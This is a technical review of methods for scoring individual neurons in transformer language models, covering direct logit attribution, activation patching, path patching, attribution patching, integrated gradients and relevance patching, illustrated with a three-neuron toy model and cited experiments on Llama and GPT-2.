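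The nearest substitute is an experiment by Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*. For each of 1,000 factual prompts, they picked 100 feedforward neurons at random, shifted each one's activation by up to 2 in either direction, and measured how steeply the right token's probability changed. In Llama 2 7B, these slopes had a correlation of 0.65 with the log-probability increase and 0.54 with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path. The correlation was 0.81 for their own method, which multiplies an ordinary gradient by the sign of the activation. Their method took 0.16 seconds on average, compared with 6.1 seconds for the log-probability increase.

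The neurons were chosen at random, so the test includes ones that no ranking would have selected. But a slope measures the effect per unit of activation, while the log-probability increase measures the neuron's whole contribution, which also depends on the size of its activation. Even a perfect measure of that contribution would not match the slopes exactly. The test also shifts activations slightly around their current values, whereas activation patching replaces them. A correlation of 0.65 suggests that the score captures a good part of a neuron's influence but also misses a good part.

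### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons that directly raise the answer's log probability value neurons. Query neurons are the ones that help to activate them, whether or not their own output favours the answer. (The names don't refer to the query and value matrices of an attention head.)

The method for finding query neurons repeats the idea behind direct logit attribution one step earlier. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product of a value neuron's input weights with it also splits into one term per earlier neuron. If a feedforward neuron adds a × v to the stream and the value neuron has input weights r, the term is a × (v · r). A query neuron can feed many value neurons, so its total score is

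query score = Σ importance(k) × a × (v · r(k)),

where k runs over the top value neurons and importance(k) is the log-probability increase of each. An attention value neuron takes its input at an earlier position as well as the last one, so this score can reach the feedforward nodes that direct logit attribution sets to zero.

In the three-neuron toy model, N1 supplies an input of 2 to both N2 and N3. If we use their direct contributions of +3 and −2 as the importances, N1's query score is 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2, while its actual effect through the two later neurons is 3 − 2 = 1. The query score multiplies N2's contribution by the input that produced it, which counts that input twice. The score is therefore not in units of logits and can only be used to rank neurons.

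N2 also has a threshold at 1. Lowering N1 from 2 to 1 switches N2 off, and lowering it further has no effect on N2, but the inner product gives both halves of the change equal weight. Yu and Ananiadou argue that ignoring the nonlinearity usually doesn't change the order of the query neurons. That is harder to assume for a gated neuron, whose activation multiplies the results from two sets of input weights.

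The inner product leaves out other effects besides the nonlinearity. Like direct logit attribution, it doesn't count a neuron's effect on attention weights. It uses the unnormalised residual stream, although normalisation rescales the stream before the value neuron receives it. It also omits a query neuron's indirect effects on the value neuron through neurons between them.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, applied a similar inner product to whole attention heads and then zeroed the heads. They studied late feedforward neurons whose output vectors strongly favour one token, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". When they zeroed heads of this kind, the token's probability fell more on prompts where the inner product had marked the head as active. The difference was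 statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, but the falls were small relative to the original probabilities, possibly because other heads compensated.

### From shallow feedforward neurons to deep ones

Yu and Ananiadou used these two scores to trace a route through both models. Feedforward neurons in shallow and middle layers activate attention neurons in middle and deep layers, which activate deep feedforward neurons. The deep attention and feedforward neurons then raise the answer's log probability. The ten highest-scoring blocks for each kind of fact were all in the second half of the network.

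Related facts tended to share attention heads. Zeroing the top 1% of heads for one kind of fact (ten heads in Llama-7B) cut the correct token's probability by 48% on average for that kind, but by only 9% for unrelated kinds. Value neurons often had readable output vectors. For example, one attention neuron in layer 23 of Llama-7B favoured "German", "Greek", "Dutch" and similar tokens. Few query neurons were readable in this way, but one in layer 7 of the same model favoured mostly place names, such as "Belgium", "Ireland" and "Vienna".

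Zeroing 300 value neurons per sentence, 200 from attention and 100 from feedforward blocks, cut the right token's probability by about 99% in both models. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons cut it by about 95%. Zeroing the same numbers of random neurons cut it by about 0.1% and 1%, respectively, but this is a weak baseline because most neurons contribute little to any one answer. These results show that both groups matter, but not that the query neurons matter because they activate the value neurons.

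*ACE* tests that link more directly, on questions that need two facts in a row, such as which country a player's sport comes from. Zeroing the top query neurons in two layers of GPT-J reduced the number of active value neurons in three nearby layers from 77 to 17, while other value neurons changed little. *ACE* also uses the distinction to edit facts, and editing both kinds of layer in Qwen3-8B gave 58% accuracy on multi-step questions about the edited facts. Accuracy fell to 45% when the edit left out the three most important query layers, and to 35% when it left out the two most important value layers. But the query layers in Qwen3-8B are deeper than in GPT-J, partly overlap with the value layers and vary with the subject of the question, so the order of layers found in older models may not hold in newer ones.

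*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* disables an attention head on prompts such as "3+5=" and looks for the neurons whose value scores change most. *Neural Incompatibility* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the score to choose which neurons to transfer from a larger Llama 2 model into a smaller one, with unstable results.

Yu and Ananiadou's claim that value neurons store knowledge goes further than their experiments support. *Darkness Visible* (2026) shows why influence and storage need separate tests. Zeroing the 20 neurons that integrated gradients ranked highest for each of 20 factual prompts raised the right token's probability by 8 percentage points on average, whereas removing a stored fact should lower it.

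### Tracing contributions across positions

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes an earlier method that traces logit contributions back to the words of the prompt, without splitting them among neurons. Suppose the streams at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next token, and the word "upon" accounts for half of the first stream and a quarter of the second. "Upon" then receives 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6 logits.

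Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, similarly extended the neuron scores with a method called logit flow, which keeps the scores for each layer and position separate instead of summing them over positions. In Llama 2 7B, on 889 prompts like "Mozart's mother is", it gave a more detailed version of the earlier route. At "Mozart", feedforward neurons in lower layers add information about him, which attention neurons then extract. At "mother" and the last position, deeper feedforward and attention neurons combine this information with the relation to produce "Maria".

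They then used logit flow to study mistakes on questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is "Leopold". On 568 questions about people, Llama 2 7B answered 52.3% correctly and gave the intermediate person, here "Maria", in 42.4% of cases. Later tokens can't influence earlier positions, so the residual stream at "mother" is the same as in the one-step question "Mozart's mother is", and its deep layers already favour "Maria". When late attention heads copy from that position, they raise "Maria" more than "Leopold".

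Yu and colleagues also ran activation patching on the same questions. The table compares the share of importance each method assigned to the first relation word ("mother" in the example) when the model answered correctly and when it answered with the intermediate person.

| Model | Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logit flow | 6.38% | 32.18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation patching | 4.98% | 18.00% |
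| Llama 3.2 3B | Logit flow | 17.50% | 40.36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Activation patching | 11.23% | 21.52% |

Both methods show that this position matters more in the wrong answers, but logit flow gives it nearly twice the share that patching does in those answers. The patching covered whole layers at each position, so it supports the account of where the mistakes arise but doesn't test the scores of individual neurons.

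## Activation patching of single neurons

In activation patching, a researcher overwrites one node's activation with its value from another run, lets the model recompute everything after it, and measures how much the logit difference changes. This change is the node's total effect for the chosen pair of prompts, including its effects through later neurons and attention weights. Direct logit attribution and the log-probability increase instead score a neuron from an ordinary run of the model.

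### The procedure

With "The parents" as the clean prompt and "The parent" as the counterfactual, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every node's activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "are" and "is".
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwriting the chosen node's activation with the stored value.
4. Let the run continue from the changed residual stream and read the new logit difference.

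Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the result in the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets by hand. If LD is the logit difference and n the node, then

effect(n) = LD(clean | do(n ← n's counterfactual value)) − LD(clean).

A negative effect means the node's clean value supported the right answer. For a feedforward neuron, changing the activation from a to a′ adds (a′ − a) × v to the residual stream at its position, and the rest of the effect comes from how later layers respond. For an attention neuron, the patch changes one value coordinate at one source position but not that head's attention weights. Those weights depend on the head's query and key vectors, which Kramár and colleagues patch as separate nodes.

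### Why total effects need not add up

In the three-neuron toy model, every counterfactual activation is zero, so each patch sets one neuron to zero.

| Neuron overwritten | N1 | N2 | N3 | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| N1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| N2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| N3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | +2 |

Patching N1 lowers the logit difference by 3, patching N2 lowers it by 3, and patching N3 raises it by 2. These effects add up to a fall of 4, although the logit difference was only 3. The extra 1 comes from double counting. N1 contributes 2 directly and a net 1 through N2 and N3, and the effects of patching N2 and N3 include that 1 again.

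Kramár and colleagues model such overlaps with a correction for each pair of nodes. Patching N1 and N2 together lowers the logit difference by 3 instead of 6, because patching N1 already switches N2 off, so their correction is −3. Patching N1 and N3 together lowers it by 3 instead of 1, so their correction is +2. N2 and N3 don't interact, so they need no correction. The separate falls sum to 4, and adding the corrections gives 4 − 3 + 2 = 3, which is the fall from patching all three neurons together.

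In real models, the sum of the individual effects can also be smaller than the joint effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched feedforward layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, one at a time and in groups of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent layers. The peak effect of a group was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of its single-layer effects, respectively. They suggest that several layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. The effects were measured in probability, which isn't additive, so the choice of measure may account for part of the excess.

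A node's effect can also change once an earlier node has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't detect this. Their test changes the earlier component, then compares a run with the later component at its clean value to a run with it at its replacement value. N2 passes this test in the toy model because its effect is 3 whether N1 is 2 or 0. For one pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Kadu and colleagues call this result exploratory.

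### Which run receives the patch

The procedure above, called noising, puts counterfactual values into the clean run. Denoising does the reverse, putting clean values into the counterfactual run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a node is necessary for the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether the node is sufficient to restore that behaviour.

The two directions give effects of the same size in the toy model, but in other cases the sizes often differ. Suppose neurons A and B both have activation 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and a later neuron C adds its activation to the logit difference.

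| Rule for C | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both: ReLU(A + B − 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Needs either: the smaller of A + B and 1 | 0 | +1 |

Noising misses a neuron when another can replace it, and denoising misses a neuron that only has an effect in combination with another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a similar result for redundant components in an idealized model. If each of several components is enough to flip a decision, patching any one in will flip it, even though removing just one has no effect.

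In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output.

Denoising results usually appear as a share of the gap between the two runs:

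recovery = (LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD clean − LD counterfactual).

A value of 1 means that the patch restored the clean logit difference, and 0 means that it changed nothing. Values above 1 or below 0 are possible.

### What replaces the activation

Some studies set the neuron's activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value. A neuron whose activation is 5 on both the original and counterfactual prompts has no effect under counterfactual patching, but setting it to zero may have a large effect.

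In the toy model, each neuron's counterfactual value happens to be zero. If we patch in each neuron's average over the two prompts instead, N1's effect is still −3, because its average of 1 is too low to activate N2. N2's effect shrinks to −1.5 and N3's to +1. N1's effect is now twice as large as N2's, although the two were equal before.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways a replacement value can do damage. It deletes what the component conveyed about the prompt, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's predictions least. The table compares replacements for attention heads and feedforward blocks in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The last column shows, for the median component, the damage from the best constant relative to the damage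 from that row's replacement.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Damage from the best constant, relative to this one |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random prompt of the same task | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

Most of the damage from setting a component to zero is therefore spoofing. Single neurons may behave differently. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. The model's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with averages and to 48% with zeros. These two results are close probably because most attention neurons have activations centred near zero. With values from random or generated text, accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%. Replacing half of the neurons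 disturbs the model far more than replacing one, so these figures are weak evidence about the error for a single node.

The results also depend on the counterfactual prompt. In the John and Mary task, when Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, patching detected one of the three heads that copy the right name. When they changed the first mention and the other name instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They also added random noise to the embedding of the second mention. On clean prompts, the three heads' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. With the noise, their attention was split almost evenly, 0.26 to 0.21, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the mechanism itself.

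### Logits, log probabilities and probabilities

To see how the measure affects the result, suppose the toy model chooses between only two tokens. The correct token then has a probability of 95% on the clean input, where the logit difference is 3, and 50% on the counterfactual input, where the difference is 0.

| Measure | N2, noising | N3, noising | N2, denoising | N3, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
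| Logit difference | −3 | +2 | +3 | −2 |
| Log probability | −0.64 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −1.43 |
| Probability | −0.45 | +0.04 | +0.45 | −0.38 |

Under noising, N3 shows almost no effect on the two probability measures, because the probability is already 95% and removing N3 can't raise it much further. Under denoising, N3 looks more than twice as important as N2 when measured by log probability.

Zhang and Nanda found the same problem in GPT-2 small, in a denoising experiment where the right name started with a probability of 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. They counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. One of the two heads known to work against the right name missed that threshold when they measured probability. Both met it when they measured the logit difference, so they recommend that metric. Kramár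 and colleagues mainly use log probability, noting that a logit difference depends on which wrong token the researcher picks, and several continuations may be plausible.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets a change spread along every route to the output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to chosen routes. To isolate a node's direct effect, a researcher overwrites the node and holds the output of every later component at its clean value.

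For a feedforward neuron at the last position, this needs no further pass through the layers. The final stream changes by exactly (a′ − a) × v, and only the final normalisation and the two logits need recomputing. With the normalisation scale s fixed, the logit difference changes by

(a′ − a) × (v · d) / s.

This is the direct logit attribution formula with the activation replaced by the change in activation. In the toy model, it gives −2, −3 and +2, which are the direct contributions with their signs reversed.

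We can isolate indirect routes in the same way. To measure N1's effect through N2 alone, we run the clean prompt with N1 overwritten and save N2's value, which is 0. We then run the clean prompt again with N1 intact and N2 set to 0. The effect is −3. The effect through N3 is +2. Adding these to the direct effect of −2 gives N1's total effect of −3.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this to any set of routes. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁ computes

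output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each route, and a researcher can replace any of the four copies separately. Each additional block doubles the number of routes. Llama-7B has 64 blocks, so it has about 18 quintillion routes, even without dividing the blocks into neurons. Researchers therefore use path patching mostly to test specific hypotheses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested which routes matter for induction heads in a two-layer model without feedforward blocks. Their initial hypothesis explained 28.2% of the heads' effect, and a revised hypothesis with more routes explained 48.6%.

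### The cost of patching every node

After the stored runs, every patch needs its own forward pass. This is practical for large components but not for neurons, as the numbers for a ten-token prompt in Llama-7B show.

| What each patch replaces | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| One block at all positions | 64 |
| One block at one position | 640 |
| One attention head at one position | 10,240 |
| One attention neuron at one position | 1,310,720 |
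| One feedforward neuron at one position | 3,522,560 |

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a hundred forward passes per second, patching each node separately would take more than ten months, and the results would cover only one pair of prompts. Researchers can reuse the outputs of layers before the patched node, since patching doesn't change them, but this saves the most computation for neurons in late layers and little for those in early layers.

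### Searching from coarse to fine

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large components and moving to smaller ones. A researcher first patches whole layers, then patches neurons only in the layers with large effects. Kramár and colleagues tested a version that randomly assigns nodes to groups, patches each group, and then patches nodes individually in the groups with the largest effects. With groups of 1,000, scoring the groups for the ten-token prompt above takes 4,834 passes, and patching the nodes in each selected group takes another 1,000.

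The search fails when effects within a group cancel. In the toy model, N2 and N3 are in the same layer, and patching that layer lowers the logit difference by only 1, while patching N1's layer lowers it by 3. A search that tests individual neurons only in the layer with the largest effect would find N1 and miss N2, although their effects are equal. Grouping neurons at random makes systematic cancellation within a layer less likely, but effects can still cancel by chance. Redundancy causes the opposite problem under noising. A group can have a large effect even though none of its neurons has any effect alone, so testing them individually finds nothing.

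Kramár and colleagues also tried patching random subsets of nodes. They estimated a node's effect by comparing the average result when the subset included it with the average when it didn't. If each node has a 50% chance of being included, the estimated fall from patching N1 in the toy model is 2.5 instead of 3, because N1 interacts with N2 and N3. In their tests, all of these searches were less efficient than attribution patching, which estimates every node's effect from gradients.

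### The "an" neuron

In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), Miller and Neo used a coarse-to-fine search to study how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the word that follows. Their clean prompt ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", after a similar sentence about a pear, and the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made "a" more likely than "an".

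They used denoising, copying clean activations into the "lemon" run one layer at a time. Two feedforward layers stood out, layers 0 and 31. Layer 0 matters for GPT-2 on almost any task, so they focused on layer 31 and patched each of its 5,120 neurons individually. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference, while the whole layer recovered 49%. The other 5,119 neurons therefore had almost no net effect, though some may have had sizeable effects that cancelled out.

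Patching each of the 36 feedforward layers and then each neuron in one layer takes 5,156 patches, compared with 184,320 for every feedforward neuron in the model. However, Miller and Neo didn't patch single neurons in the other 35 layers, so they could have missed an equally important neuron there if other neurons in its layer cancelled out its effect.

A commenter on the post asked whether Miller and Neo had tried many simple tasks and reported only the one that worked, the choice between "a" and "an". They replied that it was the first task they had investigated. They also accepted that patching showed the neuron's importance only for this prompt, which is why they had checked it on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction. But the model predicted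 "an" only about 1,500 times in that text, although the word occurred 12,000 times. The check also shows only a correlation. Kramár and colleagues saw a few nodes that responded only to a particular name in prompts like the one about John and Mary, and they note that a node could likewise respond only to a particular object in "a" and "an" prompts. Averaging over prompts can hide such nodes.

The neuron's output vector had a much larger dot product with "an" than any other neuron's. The neuron was also strongly active, so direct logit attribution would probably have ranked it highly after a single pass. Another reader objected that the length of an output vector can be arbitrary, because a network can compensate by rescaling the input weights. This is a problem for searches that use weights alone, which Miller and Neo also tried, but it doesn't affect patching, which depends on the activation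 and the output vector together.

A reader also asked why the neuron seemed to contribute only about 0.4 of the roughly 1.5 logits that layer 31 added to the difference. Miller and Neo explained that the two figures were on different scales, because the logit lens graph showed logits and the patching graph showed the share of the difference recovered. They also noted that layer 31 appeared to produce the whole difference in the logit lens graph, but patching it recovered only about half, and they weren't sure why. They suggested that layer 33 might push the "lemon" run back towards "a", and that patching layer 31 did little to prevent this.

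In a follow-up, Miller and Neo found that the neuron's input weights also point towards "an", and that the residual stream starts to align with them from about layer 16, with no single layer responsible. They concluded that the neuron is at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron. If so, it mainly strengthens a preference for "an" that earlier layers have begun to form, and the neurons that determine that "apple" requires "an" are still unidentified.

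## Estimating patching effects for all neurons from gradients

Patching every neuron in Llama-7B on a ten-token prompt takes nearly five million forward passes. Gradient methods estimate the effects of all these patches from a handful of passes. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a neuron's activation is a slope that measures how fast the logit difference changes with the activation, including its effects through all later layers. Multiplying this slope by the change in activation that a patch would make estimates the patch's total effect. Attribution patching, integrated gradients and relevance patching all work this way, but they calculate the slope differently.

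### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed the simplest version, which grew out of an unfinished project at the AI company Anthropic. With the gradient taken on the clean prompt, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every node's activation, a′.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store every activation, a, and compute the logit difference, LD.
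3. Run one backward pass from the logit difference to get its gradient with respect to every activation.
4. Multiply each node's change in activation by its gradient:

score = (a − a′) × ∂LD/∂a.

The score estimates how far the logit difference would fall if a patch replaced a with a′, so a positive score means the node supports the right answer. Kramár and colleagues compute this score with the clean run's gradient, which estimates the effect of noising, while Nanda uses the counterfactual run's gradient to estimate the effect of denoising.

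*Matryoshka attribution*, by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), notes that attribution patching is a rediscovery of a 2017 method called input times gradient. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the two factors in the score, activation difference and gradient, using the nouns "key" and "keys". A neuron that is strongly active for plural subjects and weakly active for singular ones has a large activation difference. It gets a high score only if the gradient is also large, meaning that the neuron's activity affects the choice of verb.

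One backward pass is enough for every node because backpropagation starts at the logits and works towards the input. By the time it reaches a node, it has already computed the slopes for everything that depends on that node. For a feedforward neuron with output vector v, the score becomes

score = (a − a′) × (v · G),

where G is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream at the neuron's position, just after its block.

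Direct logit attribution has the same form, a × (v · d) / s, with d / s in place of G. The vector d / s covers only the direct route from the last position's stream to the logits. G also covers routes through later neurons and attention heads, so it differs between layers and positions. With G, a feedforward neuron at an earlier position can get a nonzero score, because later heads carry its influence to the last position.

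Arora and colleagues found many such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using integrated gradients, which also estimates total effects. For prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 scored 0.151 at "secretaries", 0.037 at "near" and 0.091 at "cars", the last token. Direct logit attribution would have given it zero at the first two positions. The high-scoring neurons were mostly in middle layers at "secretaries" and in late layers at "cars". Some of those at "secretaries" responded to whether a noun was singular or plural.

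A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching, which uses two forward passes and one backward pass, takes about as much as four forward passes. Nanda estimates that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 30,000 times as much compute as attribution patching. For all the neurons of Llama-7B on a ten-token prompt, the ratio is about 1.2 million.

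The estimates also add up within a layer, so a feedforward block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a neuron's score over all positions is the sum of its scores at each position. Measured patching effects may not add up this way, because neurons in the same layer can interact through later layers. Across layers, both the estimates and the measured effects double-count influence.

A node can have a positive effect on one pair of prompts and a negative effect on another, so its scores can cancel when added across prompts. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the scores, but that average doesn't show the direction of the effect.

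Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and suggests checking them by patching the top-scoring nodes. This check will catch a node that wrongly scores high but will miss one that wrongly scores near zero, so the second error is more serious for this use.

### The slope of N1 in the toy model

In the three-neuron toy model, the logit difference is N1 + 3 × N2 − N3, where N2 = ReLU(N1 − 1) and N3 = ReLU(N1). N1 is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, so patching it lowers the logit difference by 3. As we raise N1 from 0 to 1, its direct contribution and N3's cancel, so the logit difference stays at 0. Above 1, N2 is positive, and the logit difference rises by 3 for each unit of N1.

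At the clean value of 2, the slope is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Attribution patching multiplies this by the change of 2 and gets 6, twice the true effect. In the counterfactual run, N2 is off and the slope just above zero is 1 − 1 = 0, so using the gradient from that run gives a score of 0. (N3 is exactly at its threshold there, so software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, as PyTorch does, would give a score of 2.) For N2 and N3, every version gives the correct scores of 3 and −2, because the logit difference depends on them linearly.

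The estimate for N1 is wrong because it applies the slope at one end of the change to the whole change. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also attributes errors in real models to the linear approximation, which misses the curvature along the way.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one end with the average slope along the path from a′ to a. In practice, a researcher computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

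score ≈ (a − a′) × (1/m) × Σ slope at a′ + (i/m) × (a − a′), for i = 1 to m.

For N1, the slope is 0 over the first half of the path and 3 over the second half. The average is 1.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 3, the true effect. Using too few steps leaves some error. With five steps, three of the five points lie beyond N2's threshold, so the score is 3.6. With 25 steps, it is 3.12.

The method began as a way to attribute a network's output to its inputs. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied it to single feedforward neurons in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored every neuron at the position of the blank, using the probability of "Dublin" instead of a logit difference. They had no counterfactual prompt, so the path ran from zero to the neuron's actual activation, in 20 steps:

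score ≈ a × (1/20) × Σ slope of p(answer) at (k/20) × a, for k = 1 to 20.

High scores on one prompt could also reflect the prompt's wording or grammar. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote several prompts for each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them, about four per fact. Setting the activations of these "knowledge neurons" to zero cut the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing or doubling the most active neurons instead lowered the probability by about 1%. Pairs of facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no knowledge neurons. These tests support the scores as a measure of influence, but, as with value neurons, influence on a fact's expression doesn't establish that the neurons store it.

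### Which activations move along the path

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out that integrated gradients is exact if only one component moves along the path and everything else that doesn't depend on it keeps its clean value. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slope between two points gives the difference between its values there, which in this case is the patching effect. But with m steps along the path, this version needs m forward and backward passes for each component, whereas patching needs one forward pass. With ten steps, the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. For single neurons, the exact version is useful mainly as a definition.

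Some versions reduce computation by moving many activations together. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) note that nodes can share passes as long as none of them depends on another. All the feedforward neurons in one layer meet this condition, so the number of passes grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. Llama-7B's 64 blocks, with ten steps each, require 640 forward and backward passes. Dai and colleagues probably shared passes too, because they report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, and moving BERT's 36,864 feedforward neurons one at a time, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would take 6.6 million passes.

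Sharing passes changes what the scores measure. In the earlier example of two redundant neurons, A and B, a later neuron adds the smaller of A + B and 1 to the logit difference, so noising A alone has no effect. If A and B move from 0 to 1 together, the logit difference rises until both reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so each neuron gets a score of 0.5. These scores add up to the effect of patching both neurons, but neither equals the effect of patching that neuron alone. Joint scores can therefore reveal redundant neurons that patching one neuron at a time can miss.

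The version that needs the least compute moves the input embeddings from the counterfactual prompt's values to the clean prompt's and lets activations throughout the network change in response, which takes m forward and backward passes in total. A common form multiplies each neuron's average gradient by its total change in activation. *Matryoshka attribution* calls this technically incorrect, since a neuron deep in the network may not change at a steady rate as the input moves. A variant called conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. The two forms agreed closely in the paper's benchmark tests.

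### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the formula of attribution patching but changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, based it on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at about the same time and applied it to single feedforward neurons. The score is

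score = (a − a′) × ρ,

where ρ is the slope under the following rules.

| Step in the model | Calculation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / s | Hold s constant |
| Attention | Σ α(p) × value(p) | Hold the attention weights α(p) constant |
| Swish activation | z × 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | Hold the second factor constant |
| Product in a gated neuron | y × z | Halve the gradient |

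The method leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the activations and logits are those of the original model. Like attribution patching, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass. However, researchers have to choose rules to suit each architecture, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues count as a drawback.

These rules are meant to keep the total score the same from layer to layer. A weighted sum, such as 2x + 3y, equals the total of each input multiplied by its slope. Holding s, the attention weights and the Swish factor constant turns each step that uses them into a weighted sum.

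Normalisation causes a problem for ordinary gradients. Doubling every coordinate of the final residual stream also doubles the normalisation scale s, so the logits don't change. This means that if we multiply each coordinate by its ordinary gradient and add the results, the total is zero, even if the logit difference is 3. If we hold s constant when taking the gradients, the total is 3, leaving out any constant from a final bias.

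Products need a different rule because both factors depend on the input. The gated neuron from earlier has a gate input of 4, a linear input of 2 and an activation of about 7.9. Multiplying each input by its slope gives about 7.9 for both, which adds up to twice the activation. Halving the gradient corrects this. Without the correction, the score would double at every gated neuron along a route, so the score for a route through five of them would be 32 times too large.

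Arora and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the scores of a block's inputs add up to the score of its output, so at any depth the scores of the residual stream's coordinates at all positions add up to the logit difference. The neurons of a single layer account for only part of this total, because the rest of the stream bypasses them. The proof uses a × ρ as the score. If a − a′ replaces a, the totals can differ between layers, because the constants come from the clean run and don't fit the counterfactual activations.

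The individual scores can be wrong even when their total is constant. In the toy model, N2 is on in the clean run, so relevance patching treats it as N1 − 1 for every value of N1. The slope is again 3, so N1's score is 6, the same error as in attribution patching. The total is still 3 if we count N2's threshold as a separate input with a score of −3. Llama models have no such biases in their blocks, so the total includes no bias term.

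Like direct logit attribution, relevance patching holds attention weights constant, so it omits a neuron's influence on where later heads attend. Attribution patching includes this influence. *Matryoshka attribution* tests a variant of relevance patching that lets the gradient through the attention weights, but the total is then no longer constant across layers.

The table compares the computation needed to score every neuron in Llama-7B on a ten-token prompt. For integrated gradients, it assumes ten steps and leaves out the runs that store activations. N1's scores for that method assume enough steps to make the numerical error negligible.

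| Method | Passes | N1's score in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 4,833,280 forward | 3 |
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward | 2 |
| Attribution patching, clean gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward | 6 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one node at a time | 48,332,800 forward and backward | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, one block at a time | 640 forward and backward | 3 |
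| Integrated gradients, moving the input | 10 forward and backward | 3 |
| Relevance patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 6 |

### Scoring without a counterfactual prompt

Ordinary text often has no natural counterfactual. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues then use zero in place of a′, which gives

score = a × slope.

Integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues used, averages the slope between zero and a. Attribution patching and relevance patching use the slope from the clean run. There is no second prompt to run, so they need only one forward and one backward pass.

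The score now estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, so it can be high even for a neuron that would be equally active on a counterfactual prompt.

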